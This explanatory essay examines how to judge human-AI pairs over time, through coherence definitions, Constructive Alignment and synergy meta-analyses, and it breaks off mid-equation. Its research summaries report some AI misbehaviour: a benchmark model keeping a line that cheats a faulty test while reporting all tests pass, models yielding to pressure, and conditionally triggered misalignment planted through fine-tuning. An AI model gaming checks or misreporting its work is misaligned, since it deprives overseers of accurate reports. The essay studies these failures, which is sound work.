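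Training also won't necessarily reproduce the preferences users show in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and applied best-of-n sampling to Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, using a standard reward model. Raising $n$ to 32 did not much change the share of disempowering replies, though the model that graded the replies was noisy, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. On this evidence, the reward model did not favor disempowering replies, as users appeared to, or penalize them.

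### Conditions for acceptable change

Sharma and colleagues compare what people do with their authentic values, which brings back the original difficulty if an AI can change those values too. Kanwal and Tran try to deal with this directly. Under their proposal, which they call Constructive Alignment, developers would regulate how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences, and would judge a whole trajectory instead of single answers. The system would still try to increase the person's well-being, but only by policies that meet five conditions:

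1. *Inner coherence*: conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, added up over time, stays below a limit.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit.
3. *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences are not expected to grow.
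5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

These conditions use information that the totals for Bob and Diana leave out. Epistemic integrity rules out a system that converts Bob by telling him falsehoods, but allows a trainer to encourage Diana honestly. The first two conditions are weaker, because the system can meet them by changing the person more thoroughly. Someone who enjoys clips but still thinks of themselves as a reader has an inner conflict, which the system can remove by changing their identity as well. Reflective endorsement is judged by the preferences the person ends up with, so watching clips easily meets that condition too.

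Bounded influence could stop the clips, but only if the limit is low enough. Suppose the distance between the two tastes is 1. Over nine steps of clips, the influence adds up to 9, so a limit of 5 forbids the policy and a limit of 10 allows it. The baseline matters just as much, because the influence is zero if we compare the system with a rival app that would have changed the person's taste in the same way. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also accept that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

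Kanwal and Tran's conditions therefore still rely on fixed values in the limits, the baseline and the definition of well-being, which includes objective parts of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. They acknowledge that the conditions are normative choices and that others are possible. They leave the distance measures and limits unspecified, and they report no experiment in which a system followed the conditions, so there is no evidence yet that following them would leave people better off.

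I don't think the return of fixed values defeats the proposal, because a rule about how preferences may change is less restrictive than a rule about what people should want. Under a rule against deceiving her, Ruth could become more or less forgiving without the rule needing revision. Epistemic integrity is the easiest of the five to defend for this reason, and because evidence about Daniel's conduct does not depend on what Ruth and her adviser currently think of him. But it covers only factual error, so it would not stop the system that replaced novels with clips, which never had to tell the reader anything false.

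## Coherence of the joint system as the criterion

Joint coherence is a standard for judging the person, the AI and their shared work together over weeks or months, whereas reward and agreement with human values are standards for judging what the AI does. The literature has no settled definition of joint coherence, but one can be built from older work on how living things survive.

### A definition

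Write the joint state at time $t$ as

$$z_t = (h_t, m_t, w_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the person's state, which includes what she wants, believes and can do, and how well she understands the AI. The AI's state, $m_t$, includes the model, its instructions and its memory, and $w_t$ is the state of the shared task. The trajectory is the sequence of joint states from $z_0$ to $z_T$.

Let $K$ be a set of acceptable states, determined by mutual intelligibility and compatible ends, and let $\ell$ be the number of steps allowed for recovery from a disturbance. The joint system is *coherent* over the period if, at every time $t$, either $z_t$ is in $K$ or a disturbance occurred fewer than $\ell$ steps earlier. It fails if it leaves $K$ without a disturbance, or if it is still outside $\ell$ steps after the most recent one.

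For Ruth and her adviser, $K$ might contain the states that meet three conditions:

- Ruth can explain in her own words why the adviser recommended what it did.
- At most one fact in the adviser's notes on the quarrel is out of date.
- Ruth and the adviser are working towards outcomes that are compatible.

In this example, time is measured in weeks and $\ell = 2$. In week 14 Daniel gets a new manager, several of the adviser's notes go out of date at once, and the system leaves $K$. The adviser fails if it keeps using the old notes until week 26, but if it asks in week 15 what has changed and corrects its notes, the system returns to $K$ within the limit.

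The definition still allows the pair to spend the whole six months outside $K$ if something disturbs them every second week, so a designer would also cap the total time outside. Some states, such as Daniel losing his job over a false accusation, are too bad to allow even for a week, so the designer also needs a second, larger set that the system must never leave.

### Survival as staying within limits

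The idea of staying inside a set of states comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, used it to explain survival in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose $M_1, \dots, M_k$ are the states in which a mouse is alive, and $C$ is something that happens to it. The mouse always survives $C$ exactly when $C(M_1), \dots, C(M_k)$ are all among those living states, which means that the set is stable under $C$.

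Ashby defined the set by *essential variables*, which must stay within certain limits. In a 2006 lecture, Ezequiel Di Paolo gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples, and calls behaviour adaptive if it helps keep such variables within viable limits.

In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that worked on this principle. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, an experimenter would push a critical variable away from its proper values, and the machine would change its own structure in steps. It came to rest only when it had found for itself a behaviour that kept the variable within the desired limits, which its builder had to supply.

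The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later developed *viability theory*, which deals with whether a system can stay within given limits. The states from which it can do so form the *viability kernel*, which may be smaller than $K$. Suppose, as an invented example, that $K$ requires Ruth to score at least 30 out of 100 at judging advice without help. With practice she can hold any score of 50 or more, but below 50 she loses five points a week whatever anyone does, so the kernel starts at 50. At 45 she is still inside $K$, and an inspection that week would find nothing wrong, but four weeks later she is at 25.

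The definition of coherence lets us judge what the system did over a period. If we want a warning, we can use the kernel, which concerns what the system can still do. Ruth could use it at 49 to learn that she is already in trouble.

### Someone has to choose the acceptable states

Ashby also made a bolder claim, that every isolated system with fixed laws moves towards equilibria that strongly resist change. Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, thinks parts of this are overstated, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle. Even when a system does settle, its equilibrium can be stable but bad, as when two colleagues have not spoken for ten years.

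Physiology sets the limits for a mouse, which dies if it goes too far beyond them. Ruth and her adviser have no such limits, so their joint system could keep working for years in a condition that nobody should want. Somebody therefore has to choose $K$, which is a value judgement.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $K$. Every system is coherent if $K$ contains every state, and no system is if $K$ requires that Ruth is never confused about anything. The adviser that helped Ruth plot Daniel's dismissal meets all three conditions listed above, and fails only if somebody adds a fourth that requires treating Daniel fairly. Ruth might not add it, Daniel certainly would, and the company that sells the adviser might prefer a condition that Ruth renews her subscription. Choosing $K$ therefore raises the same dispute about whose values count that arose for agreement with human values.

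### Other things called coherence

In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This is a property of a single agent, so Ruth and her adviser could each have coherent preferences and still be working against each other.

Researchers who test language models also use "coherence" to mean a score for whether an answer makes sense. A judge, usually another model, assigns the score so that the researchers can exclude gibberish before counting harmful answers. The score doesn't measure harm, so clear, well-organised instructions for poisoning someone would get a high one.

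Fabes (2026), in *Synthetic Resonance*, uses coherence in a third sense, to mean that a person's exchanges with an AI have become synchronised in timing, tone and structure. People tend to take this smoothness as a sign that the AI understands them or feels for them, and they come to feel that they have a relationship with it. Fabes thinks a good relationship also requires the AI to challenge the user, enough to prompt growth but not so much that it drives the user away. Ruth's flattering adviser would give her very smooth conversations with almost no challenge. These would be coherent in Fabes's sense even though Ruth and the adviser failed to make sense of Daniel's friendly message.

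### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The sense most likely to cause confusion in discussions of alignment comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To find out, they usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

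$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0.

One of their measures, for programming tasks, makes the arithmetic easy. Count a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0, and suppose the model passes a given test with probability $p$. The expected squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence on that test is therefore

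$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

A model that nearly always fails the test scores close to 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, so a high score does not indicate a bad model. The score describes the errors that remain, however few.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could have fully explained this result, so the team also split the answers to each question at the median length. Errors in the longer half were still less consistent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

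Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. *The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable goal.

That conclusion depends on the training objective not being seriously wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe this condition was met for their main tasks, which had clear right answers. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to account for most of the error as models improve. Training on users' approval may be such a case, because flattery is a consistent error.

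Error-incoherence and joint coherence can also lead to opposite judgments of the same adviser. An adviser that flatters Ruth in the same way every week has an error-incoherence of 0, even though the joint system is in a poor state. An erratic adviser could be part of a coherent joint system if Ruth notices odd advice and asks again. In one experiment, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Ruth does something similar when she asks for a second opinion, though this only helps if she asks before sending the email.

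### Shared goals in place of control

Several groups want to judge people and AI as one system, but they differ over what it would mean for that system to do well. The most ambitious proposal is *Align to flourish*, the mission statement of the AI research company Softmax. It treats alignment as a matter of shared goals, and uses the term *organic alignment* for what happens when individuals who depend on one another also adopt the flourishing of the whole group as a goal.

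Softmax uses the body as its model of alignment. Liver and muscle cells do different jobs, but at a deeper level both serve the organism, which becomes an individual in its own right. Softmax thinks families, teams and nations form in a similar way, and it wants a mathematical theory of the process. Its researchers train AI agents in simple game-like worlds where each agent has to learn its role while the others are still learning theirs. If small groups learn to align, each group becomes a larger agent in the next round, and this repeats until the agents can align with humans. *Align to flourish* describes this plan but reports no results.

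*Align to flourish* also argues against what most AI laboratories do, which Softmax describes as hierarchical control: the AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Control works until the person or the rules are wrong, which is more likely the smarter the AI is. It therefore works best when the AI is weak, which is when we need control least. The paper calls this a "deceptive trap".

Ruth's order to list Daniel's five missed deadlines shows what is right about this. A simple email program could not know that two of the delays were her fault, but a capable adviser might, and would then do harm by obeying. Ruth is equally mistaken in both cases, but a more capable AI could catch more of her mistakes and can do more damage by carrying them out.

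That is a real drawback of obedience, but an adviser that overrides Ruth whenever it thinks she is wrong will sometimes be wrong itself. Control at least leaves somebody able to stop it. The argument is a good reason not to rely on obedience alone, but the analogy with cells does not establish that shared goals could replace control.

### Reward for what people and AI do together

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, keep reward but change what it applies to. Standard training scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They propose to train the AI's policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise a reward summed over a joint trajectory:

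$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\Big].$$

The situation at step $t$ is $x_t$, the human's action is $a_t^H$, the AI's action is $a_t^{AI}$, and the history before that step is $\tau_{<t}$. The same reply can now score higher or lower depending on the history and on what the person does with it.

Chen and colleagues' main example is a programmer with a coding assistant. She starts by accepting its suggestions quickly, becomes careful after some turn out wrong, and relaxes again once it has been reliable for a while. An assistant that admits it is unsure may irritate her now but help her check the right things later. A reward for each reply would penalize that admission. Chen and colleagues would instead judge whether the programmer and assistant together produce correct, maintainable code with suitable human oversight. They also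 define *complementarity*, another name for synergy, as a joint reward at a given step that is greater than either could have earned alone.

Joint coherence can be written as a reward of this kind. A simple reward would give a pair one point for each week it spends in $K$. Over 26 weeks, a pair that spends six weeks in a row outside $K$ would get 20 points, as would a pair that leaves three times and returns after two weeks each time. If each departure followed a disturbance and the recovery limit is two weeks, only the second pair is coherent. Because $r^*$ can depend on the history, a designer could distinguish the two cases by adding a penalty for long absences.

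The objective is therefore general enough to include coherence, but also almost any other standard. Chen and colleagues do not say how to learn $r^*$ from people. Their proposals grew out of a two-day workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how humans and AI interact.

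They also acknowledge the danger that an AI rewarded for how the joint work turns out may learn to manage the person, for instance by withholding information or making her sceptical when that improves the result. This is the same problem as with the novels and clips, since the reward now depends partly on the person's actions.

### The person's judgement, and mutual benefit

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and treat the AI as part of the user's own thinking. They propose aligning the human-AI cognitive system through *co-regulation*, in which the person and the AI continually constrain each other. The person still sets the goals and makes the moral judgements, while the AI contributes abilities such as pattern recognition and fast calculation. On their view, the system does well if the person remains able to evaluate her own beliefs and take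 responsibility for them.

They admit that nobody has directly validated the framework and that turning its concepts into measurable variables is an open problem. To measure how closely the person and the AI are coupled, they suggest using the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is roughly how much we can learn about one from the other. It would be high if Ruth and her adviser reasoned well together, but also if she copied everything it told her. They also suggest measuring how far her conclusions depart from its advice, which would help to separate these cases.

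Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, looks at whole societies and borrows from ecology. Species that benefit each other do not always go on doing so, because one of them may begin to exploit the other. Chakraborty therefore proposes *conditional mutualism under governance*: humans and AI both gain, within institutions that keep the relationship reversible and open to challenge. The quantity to increase is

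$$J = \alpha S + \beta U + \gamma R + \delta D - \lambda C,$$

where $S$ is safety, $U$ mutual benefit, $R$ reversibility, $D$ the AI's freedom to develop and $C$ conflict. The Greek letters are weights, which somebody again has to choose.

Chakraborty proves that $J$ never falls as the system develops, but this follows from the model's definition of development as movement in the direction that increases $J$ fastest. The simulations are more informative. With moderate governance, an index of successful coexistence reached 0.991 out of 1, compared with 0.320 without governance and 0.352 with too much. Starting conditions also mattered. Of 1,225 combinations, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and the rest to a state in which neither side gained much.

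Chakraborty then disturbed the simulated societies. The well-governed one recovered within 4.0 to 7.4 units of time. The ungoverned one also recovered quickly, but it returned to its usual state of high conflict. It would have scored well on recovery speed alone, which shows why a definition of coherence needs $K$ as well as a recovery limit. These are stylised simulations, and Chakraborty does not present them as measurements of real societies.

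None of the four proposals makes "coherence" its name for success:

| Proposal | What it judges | Its own term | What counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Groups of people and AI agents | Organic alignment | The group flourishes through shared goals |
| Chen and colleagues | A person and an AI at work | Complementary alignment | High reward over the joint trajectory |
| Gutoreva and colleagues | A person's thinking with AI in it | Cognitive co-regulation | The person keeps her own judgement |
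| Chakraborty | Humans, AI and institutions | Conditional mutualism | Both sides gain, with little conflict |

Fabes does use the word "coherence", but to mean the smoothness of an exchange. The four proposals therefore support judging the joint system, but they don't specifically support coherence as the criterion.

### The argument for judging the whole over time

Put together, the reasons these proposals give make an argument with three premises:

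1. Some failures cannot be seen in any single output.
2. What people want and value shifts while they use the system.
3. Alignment has to be maintained, and is never finished.

The conclusion is that we should judge the joint system over time.

Experiments on hidden misalignment seem to support the claim about single outputs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could look aligned on the standard questions and still misbehave when a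 prompt resembled the code.

A clean test result is weak evidence of alignment. Yet each bad answer in these experiments was visible as soon as somebody found the right prompt. The results are a reason to test models in more situations, and they would be the same if no person had been involved.

Better support for this criterion comes from cases where the outputs fail together, not individually. Ruth is choosing between a private apology and a public correction, and an adviser could reasonably help with either. Suppose it argues for the private apology on Monday, the public correction on Thursday, and the private apology again the week after. Ruth never apologises, even though each transcript is acceptable on its own.

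Other failures develop in the person. Ruth could gradually lose the ability to judge advice without help, even if no transcript contains a mistake. Gutoreva and colleagues claim that such deskilling is invisible to any framework that treats the AI as an external agent. That is too strong, because even a tester who treats the AI as external could discover it by giving Ruth a problem to solve alone. But a test of the adviser's outputs would miss it, which is enough to support the premise.

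The premise about shifting values requires only that people's wants, trust or reliance change, not their deep values. If the programmer's code-checking habits change from month to month, an assistant that suited her in January may not suit her in June, even if her values have stayed the same.

The claim that alignment is "never finished" holds for some uses of AI but not others. Someone who asks an AI a single question about a train timetable has no alignment to maintain afterwards. Over six months of advice, though, Ruth changes, the office changes, and the company may update the adviser's software, so any verdict on the three of them will eventually go out of date. Softmax makes the same point more generally, describing organic alignment as a constant process of learning.

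To judge alignment over long use, we need to look at trajectories, and at the person as well as the AI, because some of the changes that matter happen in the person. Tests of single outputs are still useful. Chen and colleagues accept that such tests are easier to scale and repeat, and they present their own approach as an addition to existing alignment work.

### From trajectories to coherence

Someone who accepts the argument must still decide what to look for in a trajectory. Ruth's six months could, for example, produce either of two records. In one, she and the adviser stay inside $K$ for all 26 weeks, but at the end she and Daniel are still not speaking. In the other, after the new manager arrives, the adviser loses track of events for five weeks, well beyond the recovery limit. Then it catches up, and by week 26 Ruth and Daniel are working together happily.

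Only the first pair is coherent, but the second did better by the standard of what Ruth wanted when she was calm. All three premises can be true in both cases, so we cannot use them to decide which record is the success.

A defender of coherence could say that $K$ should have included progress with Daniel. That would give the right answer here, but only because Ruth's values, or Daniel's interests, now determine what goes into $K$. Coherence would then be a way of checking over time that the system meets a standard that comes from elsewhere.

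The argument needs another premise to make coherence the criterion. One candidate is that coherent systems usually do better by independent standards, such as the quality of the work or the welfare of the people affected. This empirical claim may be true, but it would make coherence evidence of success rather than success itself.

A more promising candidate is that coherence makes mistakes easier to correct. If Ruth can follow the adviser's reasons and its notes are up to date, each can more easily catch the other's mistakes, whatever they are trying to do. That is a good reason to want coherence in almost any system that people will use for long. But a pair can be excellent at catching mistakes in a plan they should never have made, and being able to correct mistakes is only as useful as the standard used to decide what needs correcting.

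## Measuring joint coherence

Researchers do not seem to have a validated measure of joint coherence. To validate one, they would have to show that human-AI pairs with high scores understand each other, pursue compatible goals and recover from disturbance. They can hardly do that while the term has no settled definition. In practice they measure other things, such as how well people and AI perform together, which may or may not correlate with coherence.

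Some of the ingredients can already be measured. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, note that researchers in human-computer interaction already have validated ways to measure trust, mental effort and shared awareness. These methods need surveys, trained observers or people who think aloud as they work. That is feasible for Ruth and one adviser, but not for a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Developers would rather calculate these measures from logs, but they would first have to show that the signal in the logs measures what they claim it does. Kulveit and colleagues call this the biggest challenge in transferring the older methods to AI.

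They also list metrics for human-AI teams, including mutual understanding, appropriate reliance on the AI, and recovery from mistakes and misunderstandings. These metrics come close to measuring joint coherence, but they are proposals from a position paper.

### Does the pair beat its better half?

The most common substitute is joint performance. Let $P_H$ be how well the person does a task alone, $P_A$ how well the AI does it alone, and $P_{HA}$ how well they do it together. The *complementarity condition* is

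$$P_{HA} > \max(P_H, P_A).$$

A pair that meets it has synergy. Augmentation requires only $P_{HA} > P_H$, so a pair can easily have augmentation without synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give an example from an earlier experiment, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
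|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but only the bird task meets the complementarity condition. On the review task, anyone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 73%. People scored 69%, so they overrode more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

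To combine many such experiments, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average joint score} - \text{average baseline score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}},$$

with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points. For synergy, the baseline is whichever of the two does better alone.

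Across 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, $g$ was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. Synergy was 0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision, so the negative average may reflect this arrangement more than people and AI in general.

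Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that do not generate text or images. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents search for studies, read them, extract the numbers and repeat the process as new studies appear. The latest run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. For augmentation, $g$ was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effects came with a test of the AI alone, and for these $g$ for synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

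Because the two analyses share almost no studies, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that people in experiments usually do better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, does better alone. It isn't evidence that synergy has declined since 2024, because the 2024 interval, −0.39 to −0.07, overlaps a good deal with the new one. The two AutoAnalysis figures also come from different sets of experiments. Fewer than one effect in ten has a synergy figure, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different kinds of task.

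AutoAnalysis also looked for conditions associated with better results. People gained more when the AI was better than they were. They also gained more when they and the AI did different parts of the task, and synergy was higher. Gains for people were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations or division of labour. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they tested each condition separately, so an experiment that divided the work might have done better for some other reason.

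Results varied widely around both averages. About 93% of the variation in both sets of results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular office or hospital. Small experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Removing 8 outliers from the 54 experiments changed the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20.

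The AI agents could also have missed studies or misread them. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions it checked and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes, and the human checks were small and done by the researchers themselves.

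### Why a negative figure does not prove incoherence

Suppose we could score Ruth's decisions about Daniel out of 100. She scores 60 alone, her adviser scores 70 alone, and together they score 75. Then the company upgrades the adviser, which now scores 90 alone, while the pair scores 88. Synergy has fallen from +5 to −2 because the adviser improved more than the pair did. Yet Ruth makes much better decisions than before, and she may understand the adviser just as well.

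If only the score matters, a negative figure is a good reason to ask whether the person should be involved in that task at all. But other things often matter. The law may require a human decision, or people may not trust the AI's values enough to let it act alone. Some tasks also have no score for the AI alone, because it cannot do them by itself. For example, an adviser cannot meaningfully apologise to Daniel on Ruth's behalf. The 2024 analysis left out all tasks that either the person or the AI could not do without the other.

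A positive figure does not prove coherence either. Suppose a manager and an AI each estimate how long a project will take. Both are right on average, their errors are independent, and each has an average squared error of 4. The mean of their estimates has an average squared error of 2, which is better than either achieves alone, so the combination shows synergy. But somebody else could do the averaging, so the manager and the AI don't need to understand each other or even know that the other exists.

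Joint performance does depend on one ingredient of coherence, the person's ability to tell when the AI is wrong. People could not do this with the hotel reviews. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Bansal and others, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible can make the team perform worse, because people find a more complex model harder to predict. A low joint score can therefore mean that the AI is hard to understand, but an experimenter would need other evidence to distinguish this from a strong AI paired with a weak partner.

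### Choosing tasks the AI cannot do

The choice of tasks can almost determine whether a study finds synergy. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built the programming benchmark *CentaurEval* from tasks meant to require both a person and an AI. They made the tasks hard for AI by including vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, and slow for people by including repetitive work, unfamiliar tools and a 60-minute time limit.

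They included a type of task only if a widely used model, working alone, solved at most 1 of 20 versions and several other leading models each solved at most 1 of 10. Then 45 students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The AI alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%.

Under the admission rule, the AI alone could hardly ever outperform people alone, so the complementarity condition only required people to do better with AI than without it. This is just augmentation, and AutoAnalysis suggests that most pairings pass that test. Luo and colleagues could just as validly have asked a different question by admitting only tasks that the AI solved 95% of the time. The same people with the same assistant would then have needed to beat 95%.

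The gain looks real. Successes rose from 17 to 28 in 90 attempts, and the gain was largest on the hardest tasks, where they rose from 2 to 7 in 30. The result does not quite support the claim that these tasks are beyond either party alone, since people succeeded 17 times without help. Luo and colleagues also accept that the need for collaboration depends on the model. They tested models available in July 2025, and a newer coding agent may no longer need a person for some of the tasks. Measured synergy would then disappear on those tasks even if people and agents still worked together as well as before.

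About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed. This is closer to what we want to know about a joint system than the pass rate is, but it is self-reported. It also doesn't establish that they understood the approach, and a programmer can pass the test by copying in a working method without understanding it.

### Teamwork under strain

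None of these experiments disturbs a working pair to see whether it recovers. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark comes closer. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, built it from 240 tasks, each of which a model attempts in three versions:

1. *Alone*: the model has all the facts and works by itself.
2. *Baseline*: the model works in a small team with a teammate who behaves well.
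3. *Test*: that teammate causes a problem, for instance by urging an unsafe shortcut, hiding a result or withdrawing in distress.

Only tasks that the model solves when working alone count towards its score, so a failure in the test should come from poor teamwork rather than lack of ability. The troublesome teammate follows a branching script. Other AI models label what the tested model has just written, for example as agreeing or objecting, and the label determines the teammate's next line. Every tested model therefore faces the same problem, though the conversation can vary.

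In one kind of task, the model must divide food, water and firewood with a teammate, and the best deal is the one worth most to the two sides together. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best deal every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. With a well-behaved teammate, they found it 84% of the time. When the teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave, they found it only 14% of the time. We need the solo and well-behaved versions to tell whether a model that fails under pressure is bad at arithmetic, at teamwork in general, or at handling pressure.

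The overall scores show the same pattern in a milder form:

| Model, at default settings | Well-behaved teammate | Difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 88.1 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.1 | 39.4 |

The difficult teammate lowered the scores of all 18 models, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. Gemini 4 Argon, set to reason at greater length, had the best score, 82.2. The flagship models passed at least 93% of the tests of whether they refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct, but only 45% of the tests in which an upset colleague held back a key fact.

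Some of these figures depend heavily on how Wu and colleagues defined success. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, then accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to walk away. That counts as giving in and scores zero. The deals the flagship models made under pressure were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average. A person might reasonably give up two points to stay on good terms with a colleague, so the 14% measures firmness more than how much the team lost.

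The benchmark also separates noticing a problem from dealing with it. In 62% of the flagship models' failures, the model showed some sign of recognising the problem before failing. In one coding task, Claude Opus 5.5 took over from a weaker model that had added a line to cheat a faulty test. Claude called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. Defining coherence only by whether the parties understand the situation would therefore miss many failures to recover.

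The benchmark has a large gap as a measure of joint coherence because no people take part; every teammate is either scripted or another language model. It also scores one model's conduct rather than the state of the whole team, over conversations of three to eight rounds. Wu and colleagues say someone still has to test whether the score predicts how much a model adds to other teams. But comparing a calm period with a disturbed one would also be useful for real pairs. We could record how Ruth and her adviser do while nothing changes at the office, and again after Daniel gets a new manager.

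### When both sides adapt

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, tried to measure what happens when a person and an AI both learn to work with each other. In their main experiment, the AI has to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. It sees only the nine squares around it, while its partner sees the whole map and can send short messages such as a direction or a number. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts with Li and Song's method, which lets both sides adapt, and in 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

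The "human" in this experiment was a computer program that had a set probability of changing how it communicated, and noise sometimes garbled its messages. Li and Song acknowledge that they used only simulated people and that each attempt lasted at most 80 steps. The result shows that two programs can benefit from adapting to each other in a small game, but not whether a person would adapt in the same way or want to.

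The version in which only the AI adapted also lacked a component that learned a shared code, one that matched the two sides' internal representations, and one that gave advice, any of which could explain part of the difference. Li and Song also tested variants of their method with different settings and components, and the best reached the goal only 15.6% of the time. The 85.5% result therefore seems to depend on conditions that the variants did not share.

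Their most interesting contribution for our purposes is the *Bidirectional Alignment Score*, which comes closer to a measure of joint coherence than a success rate does. It averages five quantities:

- how well each side can predict the other
- how much performance responds to small changes in the way they communicate
- how closely their internal representations match
- how safely and successfully they perform in unfamiliar conditions
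- how few steps and messages they need

The pair in which both adapted scored 68.9%, and the pair in which only the AI adapted scored 56.5%. Part of this difference is built in, because the new method trains partly on the match between representations, which also counts towards the score. The score is therefore a proxy, and it couldn't be calculated in this form with real people because it requires access to both parties' internal representations.

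Predictability is a better candidate, since we can ask Ruth what she expects the adviser to recommend and check whether she is right. But if the adviser tells her every week that Daniel is to blame, she will soon predict it perfectly without needing to understand how it reaches its recommendations. A fairer test would include new situations, in which she could be right only if she did understand this.

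### Information that neither party has alone

Performance scores show that a pair did better, but not where the improvement came from. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a more exact approach that starts from *mutual information*. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, so seeing the result gives us one bit.

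Suppose a person and an AI each hold one fair bit, independent of the other's, and the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. This rule is called exclusive-or:

| Person's bit | AI's bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we see only that the person's bit is 0, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same goes for the AI's bit. So each bit alone tells us nothing about the answer, but the two together give one full bit of information about it.

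*Partial information decomposition* splits what a person $H$ and an AI $A$ jointly reveal about an outcome $Y$ into four parts, none of them negative:

$$I(H,A;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}(H) + \text{Un}(A) + \text{Syn}.$$

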